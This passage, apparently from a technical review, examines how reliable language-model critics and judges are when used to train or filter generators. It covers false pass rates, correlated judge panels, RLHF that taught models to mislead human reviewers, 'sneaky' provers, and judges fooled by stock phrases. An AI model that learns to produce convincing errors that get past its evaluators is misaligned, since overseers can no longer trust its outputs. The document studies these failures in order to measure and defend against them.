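Zhou's main results come from small models and short problems with a single numerical answer. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds a similar problem in tasks without an answer key. It reports that judges that reasoned before scoring trained better generators than judges that didn't. But with enough training, a relatively weak generator learned to produce outputs that fooled much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. A critic can therefore be more capable than the generator and still miss flaws that the generator learns to exploit.

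### Training that misled human reviewers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether training a model on human approval makes people worse at spotting its errors. In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. During training, reward models trained on human judgements stood in for human evaluators on the reading task, and two simple tests did so on the programming task.

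Human reviewers then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. Approval rose, but correctness barely changed. The share of wrong outputs that reviewers accepted rose in every setting:

| Task and training signal | False pass rate before | False pass rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
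| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Even if the reviewers had accepted every correct output, the likelihood ratio of their approval in the first setting would have fallen from 2.4 to 1.5. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the change, since they used all the time they had for the reading questions and wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs.

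Wen and colleagues call the effect unintended because nobody asked the models to mislead anyone. They also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly recognised flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the models in their study. A method that catches deliberately planted flaws may therefore miss errors that a model learns to make as a by-product of being trained to win approval.

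Later work challenged the claim that ordinary training had caused the effect. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the experiment's code and reported their findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, published in ICLR Blogposts. The reward models never received the passages, so they couldn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The generator received passages cut so short that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, so it couldn't learn to answer them correctly.

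They then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving the full passage to both the reward model and a newer generator. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign that the generator was exploiting the reward model. When they trained the newer generator with text missing again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to learn, but perhaps not all of the original result. They tested only this setting and didn't repeat the human study. They also don't dispute that optimizing for human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

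*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes the original team's reply. The team says that shortened inputs are common in practice, and that it withheld the passages to imitate reviewers who have no time to check long sources. It stands by the word "unintended" but accepts that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

On balance, the 2024 experiment is good evidence about generators trained against critics that can't check the facts, but weak evidence about training in general. In both this experiment and Zhou's main experiment, where suppressed reasoning kept the generator from improving much, the false pass rate rose sharply when a more convincing error was easier to produce than a correct answer. Convincing errors may well also be easier to produce than correct answers on open research problems and disputed philosophical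 questions, but neither experiment tested these.

### What hidden errors look like in arguments

Before training on the reading task, the model sometimes defended one answer at the start of an argument and the other at the end, which reviewers noticed easily. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and no longer showed the signs of poor reasoning that reviewers looked for. But the reasoning was still poor, relying on selectively chosen quotations, invented evidence that sounded relevant, or subtle mistakes about cause and effect.

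In a philosophical argument, a hidden error is often something the text leaves out. Someone might argue that governments should never discount the welfare of future people, because the date at which someone lives is morally irrelevant. That premise may be true, but the conclusion also needs an unstated one, that nothing else could justify a discount. A reader might think a discount is justified because those people may never exist. A critic that checks each sentence separately will find nothing false.

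A word can also change its meaning between premises. An argument might show that an outcome is logically possible, then treat it as something that someone could bring about. Each step looks valid if the reader takes "possible" in a different sense each time. Other arguments list the available positions and refute all but one, but the list omits the strongest rival. A critic can find that mistake only if it can supply the missing position.

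Every argument leaves some premises unstated, and many of those premises are true, so an unstated premise is not necessarily an error. If the critic rejects every argument that has one, it rejects t as well as f. If it overlooks them all, a generator trained on its verdicts can learn to leave its weakest assumptions unstated.

Philosophy also lacks the answer key that exposed the problem in Zhou's experiment. A developer who trains a generator on a critic's verdicts about arguments sees only the pass rate, which rises both when the arguments improve and when their errors become harder to detect. In the first worked example, the third-round pass rate of 0.87 came from an accuracy of 0.76 and a false pass rate of 0.80. With the same true pass rate, an accuracy of 0.20 and a false pass rate of 0.87 would also give a pass rate of 0.87.

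## Repeated, additional and independent checks

A developer who doubts a critic can run it again, add other critics or replace it with a new one. How much evidence this restores depends on whether the new check catches errors the old one missed.

### Two critics instead of one

Suppose two critics each accept a correct output with probability t = 0.9 and a wrong one with probability f = 0.05, and an output passes only if both accept it. If their errors are independent, a correct output passes with probability 0.81 and a wrong one with probability 0.0025. The likelihood ratio is 324, the product of the two critics' individual ratios of 18. Aksu proves that likelihood ratios multiply whenever the checks are independent given whether the output is correct. With the base rate of 0.1 from the first worked case, the second critic raises credibility from 0.67 to 0.97.

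A few independent checks can overcome even a very low base rate. If one output in 1,000 is correct, an output that passes four such critics has a credibility of 0.99. However, only 66% of correct outputs pass all four.

Now suppose that 4% of wrong outputs always fool both critics. Each critic still has f = 0.05, so it must pass about 1% of the other wrong outputs. Both critics then pass a wrong output with probability 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0104² = 0.0401, and the likelihood ratio is only 20. Testing each critic separately would not reveal these shared errors, because each critic's error rates are unchanged.

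| Critics that must all accept | Likelihood ratio, independent errors | Likelihood ratio, 4% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 324 | 20 |
| 3 | 5,832 | 18 |
| 4 | 104,976 | 16 |
| 10 | 3.6 trillion | 9 |

If the critics share the blind spot, adding a third makes a pass weaker evidence. The third critic rejects another tenth of the correct outputs but passes nearly all the wrong outputs that the first two passed. The loss is smaller if the critics tend to reject the same correct outputs. Even then, the ratio can't exceed 1/0.04 = 25, however many critics with this blind spot the developer adds.

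### Running the same critic again

A language-model judge may give different verdicts on the same output, so developers sometimes run it several times and take the majority verdict. Iyengar models this by giving each output its own probability of acceptance on a single call. Let T_k and F_k be the true and false pass rates for a majority of k calls. With unlimited attempts at a task, k calls lower the credibility of an accepted output compared with one call exactly when

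F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1

Voting does harm when it multiplies the false pass rate by a larger factor than the true pass rate. A rise in the false pass rate alone isn't enough.

For example, suppose that a judge accepts each correct output 90% of the time. It accepts each output in a fifth of the wrong ones 70% of the time and never accepts the rest. One call has a false pass rate of 0.14 and a likelihood ratio of 6.4. With a majority vote of nine calls, the true pass rate rises to 0.999, but the false pass rate rises to 0.18 and the ratio falls to 5.5. If the judge instead accepted each output in that fifth 40% of the time, nine calls would lower the false pass rate from 0.08 to 0.05 and raise the ratio from 11 to 19. Voting makes the judge's more frequent verdict on an output more likely, so it reduces error only on outputs that the judge gets right in most calls, and increases it on those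 that the judge gets wrong in most calls.

Iyengar found both effects when each call went to one of the eight judges described earlier, chosen at random. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine raised the pass rate of wrong answers from 0.507 to 0.534 and that of correct answers from 0.931 to 0.955, so the likelihood ratio fell from 1.84 to 1.79. Nine calls lowered the credibility of accepted answers on 61% of the problems, although the average over all problems stayed at about 0.72. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, which explains why more calls didn't help.

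On the science questions in GPQA, voting over nine calls cut the pass rate of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of correct answers by 7%. The average credibility of an accepted answer rose from 0.57 to 0.64. With 64 candidates per question, the share of questions answered correctly rose by 4.8 percentage points. Voting helped the same judges on this benchmark but not on the other, so a developer has to measure whether it helps in a given case.

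### Panels of different models

Judges from different companies can still share blind spots. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of critics used in training, reports that nine leading judges provide about as much information as two independent ones. That estimate comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families. In the main task, each judge decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 human annotators.

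Kohli recorded which items each judge got wrong and calculated the correlation between every pair of judges' errors. The number of effective votes is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

where k is the number of judges. The formula gives the number of independent judges whose average vote would be equally noisy. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges had 9/4.13 = 2.18 effective votes, with a 95% interval of 2.07 to 2.31. The first five judges already supplied 1.96. At that correlation, a panel of any size has fewer than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

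The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation of independent judges with the same individual error rates. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong about 9% of the time. The best single judge was right 71.8% of the time, and on two similar datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the actual and independent panels, even when Kohli gave them the correct labels.

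Some items are harder than others, which makes judges fail together. Kohli's simulation allowed for this by grouping items by how much the human annotators disagreed, and difficulty explained only 7% of the gap, or 13.5% with a finer grouping. But human disagreement may not capture everything that makes an item hard for a language model, so the rest of the gap isn't necessarily due to similar training.

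A moderate correlation between critics' false passes weakens the combined check most when each critic rarely passes wrong outputs. If the false passes of the two critics with t = 0.9 and f = 0.05 had a correlation of 0.39, both would pass 2.1% of wrong outputs, compared with 0.25% if their false passes were independent. The likelihood ratio would be 39 instead of 324. This is still about twice the ratio for one critic, so a second critic is worth having.

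Kohli's panel included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked newer judges which of two responses was better. The table gives their results on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models and judges.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
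|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All of the above | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three strongest judges came from different companies but made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The correlation between leading judges from different companies (0.42) was about the same as between Gemini models (0.40). Between a leading judge and a small open-weight one, it was only 0.07.

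Wrong labels in the benchmark could account for part of the overlap in strong judges' errors, because judges who all answer a mislabelled pair correctly are all marked wrong. If 3% of the labels were wrong, two independent judges who each erred on 5% of pairs would appear to have errors correlated at about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that adding label errors barely changed the correlation among their open-weight judges, but those judges err so often that a few wrong labels make little difference.

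Adding the small models doubled the number of effective votes, but the eleven-judge majority was less accurate than the three best judges. A simple majority gives a judge with 66% accuracy the same weight as one with 92%. On a second dataset, where the leading models were right only about 68% of the time, the mixed panel did best. Independence is therefore useful only when combined with accuracy, and the number of effective votes doesn't predict a majority's accuracy. Hossain and colleagues also show that average correlation can fall while majority decisions become less reliable, if some judges fail on the same outputs.

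### Panels facing a trained generator

The judges in those studies evaluated outputs that no one had optimized against them. Zhou tested a panel on the convincing wrong answers that his self-play training had produced. The panel accepted an answer only if its Qwen, Llama and Gemma models all accepted it.

| | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| False pass rate of the panel | 0.438 | 0.552 |
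| True pass rate of the panel | 0.749 | 0.638 |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.71 | 1.16 |

These figures come from the training run with the smallest effect. Averaged over three runs, the panel passed 65% of wrong answers after training. The Qwen judge alone had a likelihood ratio of 1.07 after training, so adding two judges from other families made little difference.

The panel failed more because training against the Qwen judge had made the answers more convincing to all three judges than because the judges' errors were correlated. After training, the judges separately passed 91%, 57% and 92% of the wrong answers. If their errors had been independent, all three would have passed 47% of the wrong answers, not far below the observed 55%. When Zhou trained the generator against the whole panel, the panel's false pass rate rose from 41% to 73%, and the rate for a larger judge not used in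 training rose from 56% to 85%.

Zhou argues that no monotone voting rule can avoid such a blind spot. A rule is monotone, as majority and unanimity are, if changing one judge's verdict from reject to accept can never change the panel's verdict from accept to reject. If each judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks, the panel's chance of accepting it can't fall as plausibility rises. And if a wrong answer is plausible enough that every judge almost certainly accepts it, the panel almost certainly accepts it too.

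The last step is close to a tautology, since any sensible panel accepts an output that every member accepts. The argument depends more on the assumption that a single quality, plausibility, causes every judge's mistakes. A judge that checks something else, such as whether a program runs, can reject the outputs that look most convincing. A panel that includes that judge and requires unanimity then avoids the blind spot. In practice, it helps to add a critic that works differently, and this may matter more than adding one from a different company.

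### Judges that commit to an answer first

Zhou got a much larger improvement by changing the order in which a judge works. He first told the Qwen judge to recompute the answer independently and to reject the generator's answer if unsure, but it still passed 71.9% of wrong answers on a 128-question test. He then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the generator's, which remained visible, and the false pass rate fell to 1.2%.

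In a stricter version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the generator's answer, and a program accepted that answer only if the two matched. On the full test set, it accepted 97% of correct answers and about 1% of wrong ones, both before and after self-play. A correct answer was thus more than 80 times as likely to pass as a wrong one.

A judge that solves each problem independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false pass rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. The Qwen judge solved 93% of the problems by itself, which puts the limit at about 7%. Its false pass rate under the earlier instruction was 71.9%, about ten times that limit, so the answer it was shown must have influenced its calculation.

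If a is the share of problems the judge solves, and m is the chance that its wrong answer is the same as the generator's wrong answer, then

likelihood ratio of a match = a / ((1 − a) × m)

assuming the judge is equally accurate whether or not the generator was right. In Zhou's experiment a was 0.93, and the observed false pass rate implies an m of about 0.17. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match, so m = 1. A judge that is right 60% of the time then gives a ratio of only 1.5. On a very hard problem with a popular wrong answer, say a = 0.05 and m = 0.1, the ratio is 0.53, and a match is evidence that the answer is wrong.

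The method therefore works best where the judge could have answered the question itself. Zhou's judge was much more accurate than the generator, whose reasoning he had suppressed, so a developer in that position could have submitted the judge's answers instead. Results were weaker on programming problems, where the judge had to compare its own solution with the generator's. When the judge's favourite of 16 programs was selected, the gap between the share of programs the judge passed and the share that worked fell from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge. It grew from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

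Having the judge commit to its own answer first also helped in training. When Zhou rewarded the generator only for matching the judge's independent answer, none of about 380 wrong answers earned the reward. This prevented convincing errors from increasing, but it didn't improve the generator's mathematics, as its accuracy stayed roughly flat.

A proof or a philosophical argument has no short answer for a judge to match. The judge could commit to a view on the conclusion, but it would then accept even bad arguments for conclusions it already believed. It might do better to commit to objections. For example, before reading an argument about discounting future welfare, the judge could list the main reasons for a discount, then check whether the argument deals with each one. This would target errors of omission. Zhou leaves open-ended outputs to future work, so it is unknown whether this lowers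 f.

### Replacing the critic

Once a generator has learned to produce errors that one critic misses, a new critic that misses different errors can restore much of the evidence a pass provides. In the first worked example of training on verdicts, three rounds brought credibility to 0.78, and another pass from the same critic would have provided almost no further evidence. If the developer adds a critic that passes 90% of correct outputs (t = 0.9) and 5% of the remaining errors, a pass from it has a likelihood ratio of 18 and raises credibility to 0.98. That ratio will also fall if the developer then trains against the new critic.

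Gao and colleagues' projection for k fresh critics, mentioned earlier, comes from applying their reinforcement learning law in k stages. Each stage covers a distance d/k and adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the gold score. If the distances add up, the total is

gold score = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The α term is the same as with a single critic, so replacement doesn't reduce the ordinary loss from selecting on noise.

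The formula also implies that ten critics would allow ten times the peak improvement of one, because each stage could reach the same peak before the next began. This is implausible as a general rule, since a generator that has already improved nine times probably has less left to gain than the original. The formula is better read as a reason to expect some benefit than as a forecast of its size.

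### Retraining the critic on what fooled it

A developer can also show the critic the outputs that fooled it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. The critic was a small language model, and the generator was a larger one that earned rewards for solutions that convinced the critic. These solutions had to be correct when the generator played a helpful role and wrong when it played a "sneaky" one.

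In each round, the team trained a fresh copy of the critic to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using a mixture of solutions from all earlier rounds, and then trained the generator against it. Over the rounds, the sneaky generator needed more and more training to find convincing errors. To check that this wasn't a quirk of the setup, the team also trained separate attackers with three different reward rules. After the first round, 8,000 training steps weren't enough for any of them to fool a critic with a hundredth of the generator's computing power. Two could still fool a critic ten times smaller until the fifth round.

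Training became unstable when the critic was 10,000 times smaller than the generator. A critic as large as the generator didn't become harder to fool, perhaps because a generator similar to its critic can predict the critic's mistakes more easily. The team could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause of either failure.

Over the rounds, human reviewers given 45 seconds per solution became more accurate at judging the helpful generator's solutions but less accurate at judging the sneaky generator's. The second result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The wrong solutions that still convinced the critic contained fewer and subtler mistakes. A retrained critic may therefore pass fewer errors, but those it passes can be harder for the next reviewer to find.

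The method has two other drawbacks. The helpful generator was less accurate than one trained only to get correct answers, a loss the team calls a legibility tax. Retraining the critic also required the correct answers, which nobody has for open research problems or philosophical disputes. Kirchner and colleagues note that their attacks were far from complete. A critic's resistance to the attacks tried so far does not bound its worst-case false pass rate.

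Later work supports that caution. Some language-model judges accept answers that contain only a particular symbol or stock phrase. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a judge was retrained to reject such tricks. Over ten training runs, the average number of false passes fell from 655 to 42, and the retrained judge prevented all eight collapses in which the generator had learned to submit mostly junk. But a new search found other tricks that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

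In another experiment they describe, a trusted answer key replaced a flawed critic on some training steps. For milder flaws, using the key on every tenth step meant that progress was delayed rather than permanently lost. For the worst flaw, the key had to be used on every second step to prevent collapse, and even then the generator kept producing the feature that the flawed critic rewarded. Only seven of the 58 studies in their survey tested a defence against exploitable false passes while the generator was training, and each of those seven covered one task or a few models.

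### The cost of reusing a hidden test

Developers often check progress with a set of test questions kept out of training. The test still loses value if they repeatedly use its results to decide what to do next.

Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and reports only the total score. If someone submits 1,000 sets of random answers, the best set will score about 55% by luck, as in best-of-n. If they then reverse all the answers in each set that scored below 50% and take the majority answer to each question, the combined answers will score about 79% on the hidden test, but the same method will score 50% on new questions. This works because each score gives a little information about the hidden answers, and the majority vote combines that information. Even 100 submissions can reach about 60%.

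Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed a remedy in *The Reusable Holdout* (2015). The analyst can query the hidden data only through a program. When a result on the hidden data is close to the result on the training data, the program reports only the training result, which gives the analyst no new information about the hidden data. When the two differ by more than a threshold, it reports the hidden result with some random noise added. The analyst can ask many more questions this way than with direct access, but the program can reveal a difference only a limited number of times.

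The same caution applies to any trusted check on a critic. Zhou's answer key remained a fair test of his generator because he used it only to measure the results. If he had trained a hundred versions of the generator and kept the one that scored best on the key, that score would have been too high. A similar problem arises when an independent reviewer comments in detail on every draft, because each new draft responds to what that reviewer noticed.

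### Formal proof checkers

A formal proof checker doesn't become less reliable in this way. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the author writes the statement and every step of the proof in code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. If the kernel is sound, it accepts only proofs of statements that follow from the axioms, so the false pass rate for the formal statement is zero for every generator, no matter how many attempts it makes or how long it trains against the checker.

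The formal statement may still not mean what its author intended. A definition might exclude the difficult cases, or two assumptions might contradict each other, which would make anything provable. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, five collections of formal problems had 4,833 reported defects, 398 of them confirmed by machine. The defects included trivially true statements, statements that no one could prove, and loopholes in the software around the checker. In a separate system that translated answers into formal statements before trying to prove them, 84.5% of the accepted answers were correct.

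Search can still favour these errors if the generator attempts many problems. Suppose that a team translates 1,000 open problems into Lean and mistranslates 50. The generator proves 2% of the correctly translated statements but half of the mistranslated ones, because many of those are accidentally easy. It produces 19 proofs of intended statements and 25 of unintended ones. All 44 proofs are valid, but only 43% settle the intended problem. In the human review of Aletheia's informal proofs, most of the technically correct responses likewise answered a question that Erdős hadn't intended.

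The danger is greater if the generator also writes the formal statement. Each attempt can then produce a new translation, and a long enough search may find one that is easy to prove because it is wrong. Choosing the statement before the search begins and keeping it unchanged prevents this. People can then concentrate on checking the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

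The 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 show the difference between the two kinds of evidence, because only some came with formally checked proofs. For those, a reader needs to check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim, but doesn't need to know how many attempts the model made. The credibility of the others depends on how often wrong proofs got past whatever checks OpenAI used and on how hard the problems were. The model worked on roughly 4,000 problems, so even a small false pass rate could have produced many wrong manuscripts. For instance, if 3,000 problems had yielded only wrong proofs, a critic with f = 0.05 would have let 150 through.

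A proof checker would catch a sign error in a step of a proof, but it would accept one in the theorem's statement if the resulting statement was provable. It also does not check a manuscript's other claims, such as that the result is new.

For a philosophical argument, a formal checker can establish only that the conclusion follows from the premises. This helps expose some hidden errors, because the proof fails until every premise it needs is stated, and a faithful translation uses two different symbols for a word that changes meaning partway through. But a generator can make any argument valid by adding a premise that assumes the disputed point. A reader still depends on critics with false pass rates above zero to judge whether the premises are true and whether the symbols mean what the original words meant.

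## Estimating what a pass is worth

A sound proof checker never passes an invalid formal proof, but for other critics someone has to measure the false pass rate. The work has four steps:

1. Define what counts as a correct output.
2. Collect correct and wrong outputs that the generator made under the same selection pressure as the ones readers will rely on.
3. Run the critic on both groups to find t and f.
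4. Combine t and f with the base rate to get the credibility of a pass, and work out how uncertain it is.

### Labelling the outputs

The definition of "correct" comes first because it can change the critic's error rates even when its verdicts stay the same. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) studied optimization models, sets of equations that describe a planning problem, such as how many vans to hire within a budget. Researchers usually count such a model as correct if solving it gives the known best value. But when Li and Hai put single errors into correct models, 24% of the 5,545 altered models still gave the right value. If a critic accepts one of these, that is a false pass only if "correct" means having the right equations, not just giving the right value.

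Labelling errors matter most when f is small. Suppose half of the outputs are correct, t = 0.9 and f = 0.01, so the likelihood ratio is 90. If the labellers mark 2% of the correct outputs as wrong, the critic will pass most of those, and the measured f will be 0.027. The ratio then appears to be only 33. Gupta and Joshi describe a real case in which programs passed the original MBPP tests but failed the extended ones. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong.

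### Sampling under the same selection pressure

Optimization favours the errors that the critic misses, so a false pass rate measured on ordinary errors will usually be too low for optimized outputs. Zhou's hidden answer check could detect the rise in f because he applied it to answers from both before and after training.

If a developer has trained the generator, the test outputs should therefore come from its final version, before the critic filters them. If the system keeps the highest-scoring of 100 candidates, there may be no pass mark and so no t or f to measure. The developer can instead repeat the whole selection many times and label each winner as correct or incorrect. The credibility is the share of winners that are correct.

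The test problems should also be as hard as the ones the system will face. Gupta and Joshi report that one critic's false pass rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83 as the generator became stronger. The same critic rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

Iyengar estimated these rates from small pilots, typically 8 to 64 labelled attempts per task, and found that pooling the tasks could make a critic look too good. On SWE-bench Verified, a working patch outscored a faulty one 79% of the time when he compared patches across all bugs, but 75% of the time when both patches were for the same bug. The critic gave higher scores to patches for easy bugs, which inflated the pooled figure.

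A developer can also search for outputs that fool the critic. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3-70B accepted an average of 81% of answers that consisted only of a symbol or a stock phrase, and GPT-4o accepted 15%. An ordinary sample of wrong answers might not include any like these. But one reward model in their survey failed when a generator trained against it, even though a direct attack had not fooled it. They recommend measuring both error rates on the generator's own outputs at the start and end of training, and also testing language-model critics with adversarial examples.

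### Confidence limits on the false pass rate

Suppose a critic rejects all of 100 independent wrong outputs. The observed f is zero, but a critic with a small positive f could easily produce the same result. The probability of no false passes is (1 − f)^100, which falls to 5% when f is about 0.03, so the test rules out values of f above about 3% at 95% confidence. With t = 0.9, this shows only that the likelihood ratio is at least about 30. For larger samples with no false passes, the upper limit on f is roughly 3 divided by the number of wrong outputs.

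| Wrong outputs, none of which passed | Upper limit on f (95% confidence) | Likelihood ratio supported if t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 6.5 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 91 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 301 |

Whether a ratio of 30 is enough depends on the base rate. If one output in ten is correct, a ratio of 30 gives a credibility of 0.77. If one in a thousand is correct, as might be true of open research problems, it gives only 0.03. A credibility of 0.9 would then require a ratio of about 9,000. Supporting that ratio would take testing the critic on about 30,000 wrong outputs with no false passes.

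If some wrong outputs do pass, most of the uncertainty about the credibility of a pass still comes from f. Suppose that 5 of 100 wrong outputs pass, and that t = 0.9 and p = 0.1 are known exactly. The 95% interval for f is 0.016 to 0.113, so the credibility of a pass could be from 0.47 to 0.86. Measuring t on 100 correct outputs adds much less uncertainty. If 90 of them pass, the interval for t is 0.82 to 0.95.

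These limits assume independent trials, but wrong outputs for the same problem tend to pass or fail together. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a checker's failures had a correlation of 0.53 among eight attempts at the same problem. If false passes were equally correlated, 96 wrong outputs from 12 problems would count as only about 20 independent ones. Even if none of the 96 passed, the test would support a ratio of only about 6.

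### Planted errors

An experimenter who puts errors into correct outputs already knows which outputs are wrong. In July 2026, Li and Hai reported a test with 60 faithful optimization models and 132 altered ones, 12 for each of 11 kinds of alteration, such as reversing an inequality or leaving out a constraint.

The paper's checker changes the numbers in a problem and looks for impossible changes in the result. For example, if a larger budget makes the best plan worse, the model must be wrong. The paper compares this checker with a threshold tester, which flags models that barely respond to extreme changes, and with several language-model judges.

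Li and Hai call a flag a "positive", so their "false positive" is a correct model that the checker flags, called a false rejection here. The true pass rate t is one minus their false positive rate, and the false pass rate f is one minus their detection rate.

| Checker | Altered models flagged | Faithful models flagged | t | f | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Hai's checker | 47.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.9 |
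| Threshold tester | 78.8% | 56.7% | 0.43 | 0.21 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B judge | 87.1% | 53.3% | 0.47 | 0.13 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B judge | 43.2% | 1.7% | 0.98 | 0.57 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash judge, one verdict | 91.7% | 20.0% | 0.80 | 0.08 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash judge, vote of five | 93.2% | 11.7% | 0.88 | 0.07 | 13 |

A flag from Li and Hai's checker proves that a model is wrong, provided the checker read the problem correctly, but a pass is only weak evidence that the model is right. The 60 faithful models had already passed this checker, but it also flagged none of 326 faithful models in a larger test. Li and Hai rank checkers by t − f, which puts their own above the Qwen judge. For a reader who sees only the models that passed, however, a pass from the Qwen judge is stronger evidence.

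The results also depend on which alterations count as errors. Two of the 11 kinds leave the best plan unchanged, including one that doubles every cost in the total to be minimized. Without the 24 models altered in these two ways, the single-verdict DeepSeek judge misses 3 of 108 errors instead of 11 of 132, and its likelihood ratio rises from 9.6 to 29. But with so few misses, the upper limit on f is still about 7%, which supports a ratio of only about 11.

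Because the panel has equal numbers of each kind of error, its overall f applies only to a generator that makes them in equal numbers. In the larger test, Li and Hai's checker caught every model that maximized when it should have minimized, but only 27% of those that attached a number to the wrong item. Reporting f separately for each kind of error lets a reader recalculate the overall f for a generator with a different mix of errors.

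The test should also give the critic the same information it will have in use. When Li and Hai's checker had a description of the correct structure, it caught 43% of missing constraints. Without that description it caught none, because nothing in the altered model showed that a constraint was missing.

The DeepSeek judge's planted-error results carried over only partly to real outputs. On 5,769 models that Qwen2.5-7B had written, the judge flagged 96.5% of those that gave the wrong value and 35.6% of those that gave the right one, so t was 0.64, compared with 0.80 in the planted test, and the likelihood ratio was 18. A pass raised the probability of a right value from 0.34, the share of all the models that gave one, to 0.90. Some of the flagged models with right values may have had faulty equations, in which case t would be higher under a stricter definition of a right model.

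### Error rates measured elsewhere

The error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected vary too much for developers to estimate their own critic's rates from published tests of similar critics.

| Critic and outputs tested | t | f | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker, MATH-500 | 0.90 | none observed | no upper limit |
| Language-model critic, MATH-500 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 2.5 |
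| Weak judge, medical marking criteria | 0.93 | 0.10 | 9.0 |
| Weak judge, science marking criteria | 0.96 | 0.20 | 4.8 |
| AceMath-7B reward model, deliberately corrupted answers | 0.61 | 0.02 | 30 |

The researchers checked the medical and science verdicts against a panel of stronger language models, so they missed any errors the panel shared with the weak judge. The reward model's low f was measured on planted errors and may not hold for errors a generator learns to make. Researchers who searched for short strings that fool a judge found some with false pass rates above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset.

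### Comparing a critic with no critic

A critic's error rates don't show whether adding it improves the final result. To find that out, a developer has to run the same system without the critic, on the same budget.

*The Critic Can Hurt* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for automated machine learning, in which a system tries many ways of building a predictive model and keeps the best. In each of eight rounds, a language-model critic read the results so far and chose which of 96 options to try next, while the comparison system chose at random. With Llama-3.1-8B as the critic, the final model was worse on seven of eight datasets. On the worst one, the chance that the model ranked a random positive case above a random negative one fell from 0.93 with random choice to 0.68 with the critic. Perfect guidance would have added less than 0.01.

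More capable critics usually did less harm, but a 70-billion-parameter critic still did slightly worse than random choice on five of six datasets. With 250 options and 20 rounds, the harm from the 8-billion-parameter critic largely disappeared on the three datasets tested.

This critic steered a search and didn't accept or reject outputs, so the experiment gives no estimate of t or f. The same design still suits a critic that accepts or rejects outputs, if you compare the accepted outputs with a random sample from the same generator. Du and colleagues also ran the random search twice with different seeds, which helps show how large a difference can arise by chance.

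### Arguments for a claim and for its negation

Philosophical arguments have no answer key, but an experimenter can take an argument that most experts accept and plant a fallacy in it, such as a word that changes meaning or an incomplete list of positions. This measures f only for errors the experimenter thought of, and a trained generator may have learned others. A missing premise may be especially hard to detect, for the same reason that Li and Hai's checker couldn't find missing constraints without a description of the correct structure.

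Another test doesn't require anyone to know which conclusions are true. A generator writes arguments for a claim and, with equal effort, for its negation. Suppose the critic passes a share r of the arguments for the claim and a share r′ of those for the negation. Every argument for the false side is unsound. If the claim is false, the false pass rate for that side is r. If the negation is false, it is r′. Either way,

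false pass rate for the false side ≥ the smaller of r and r′

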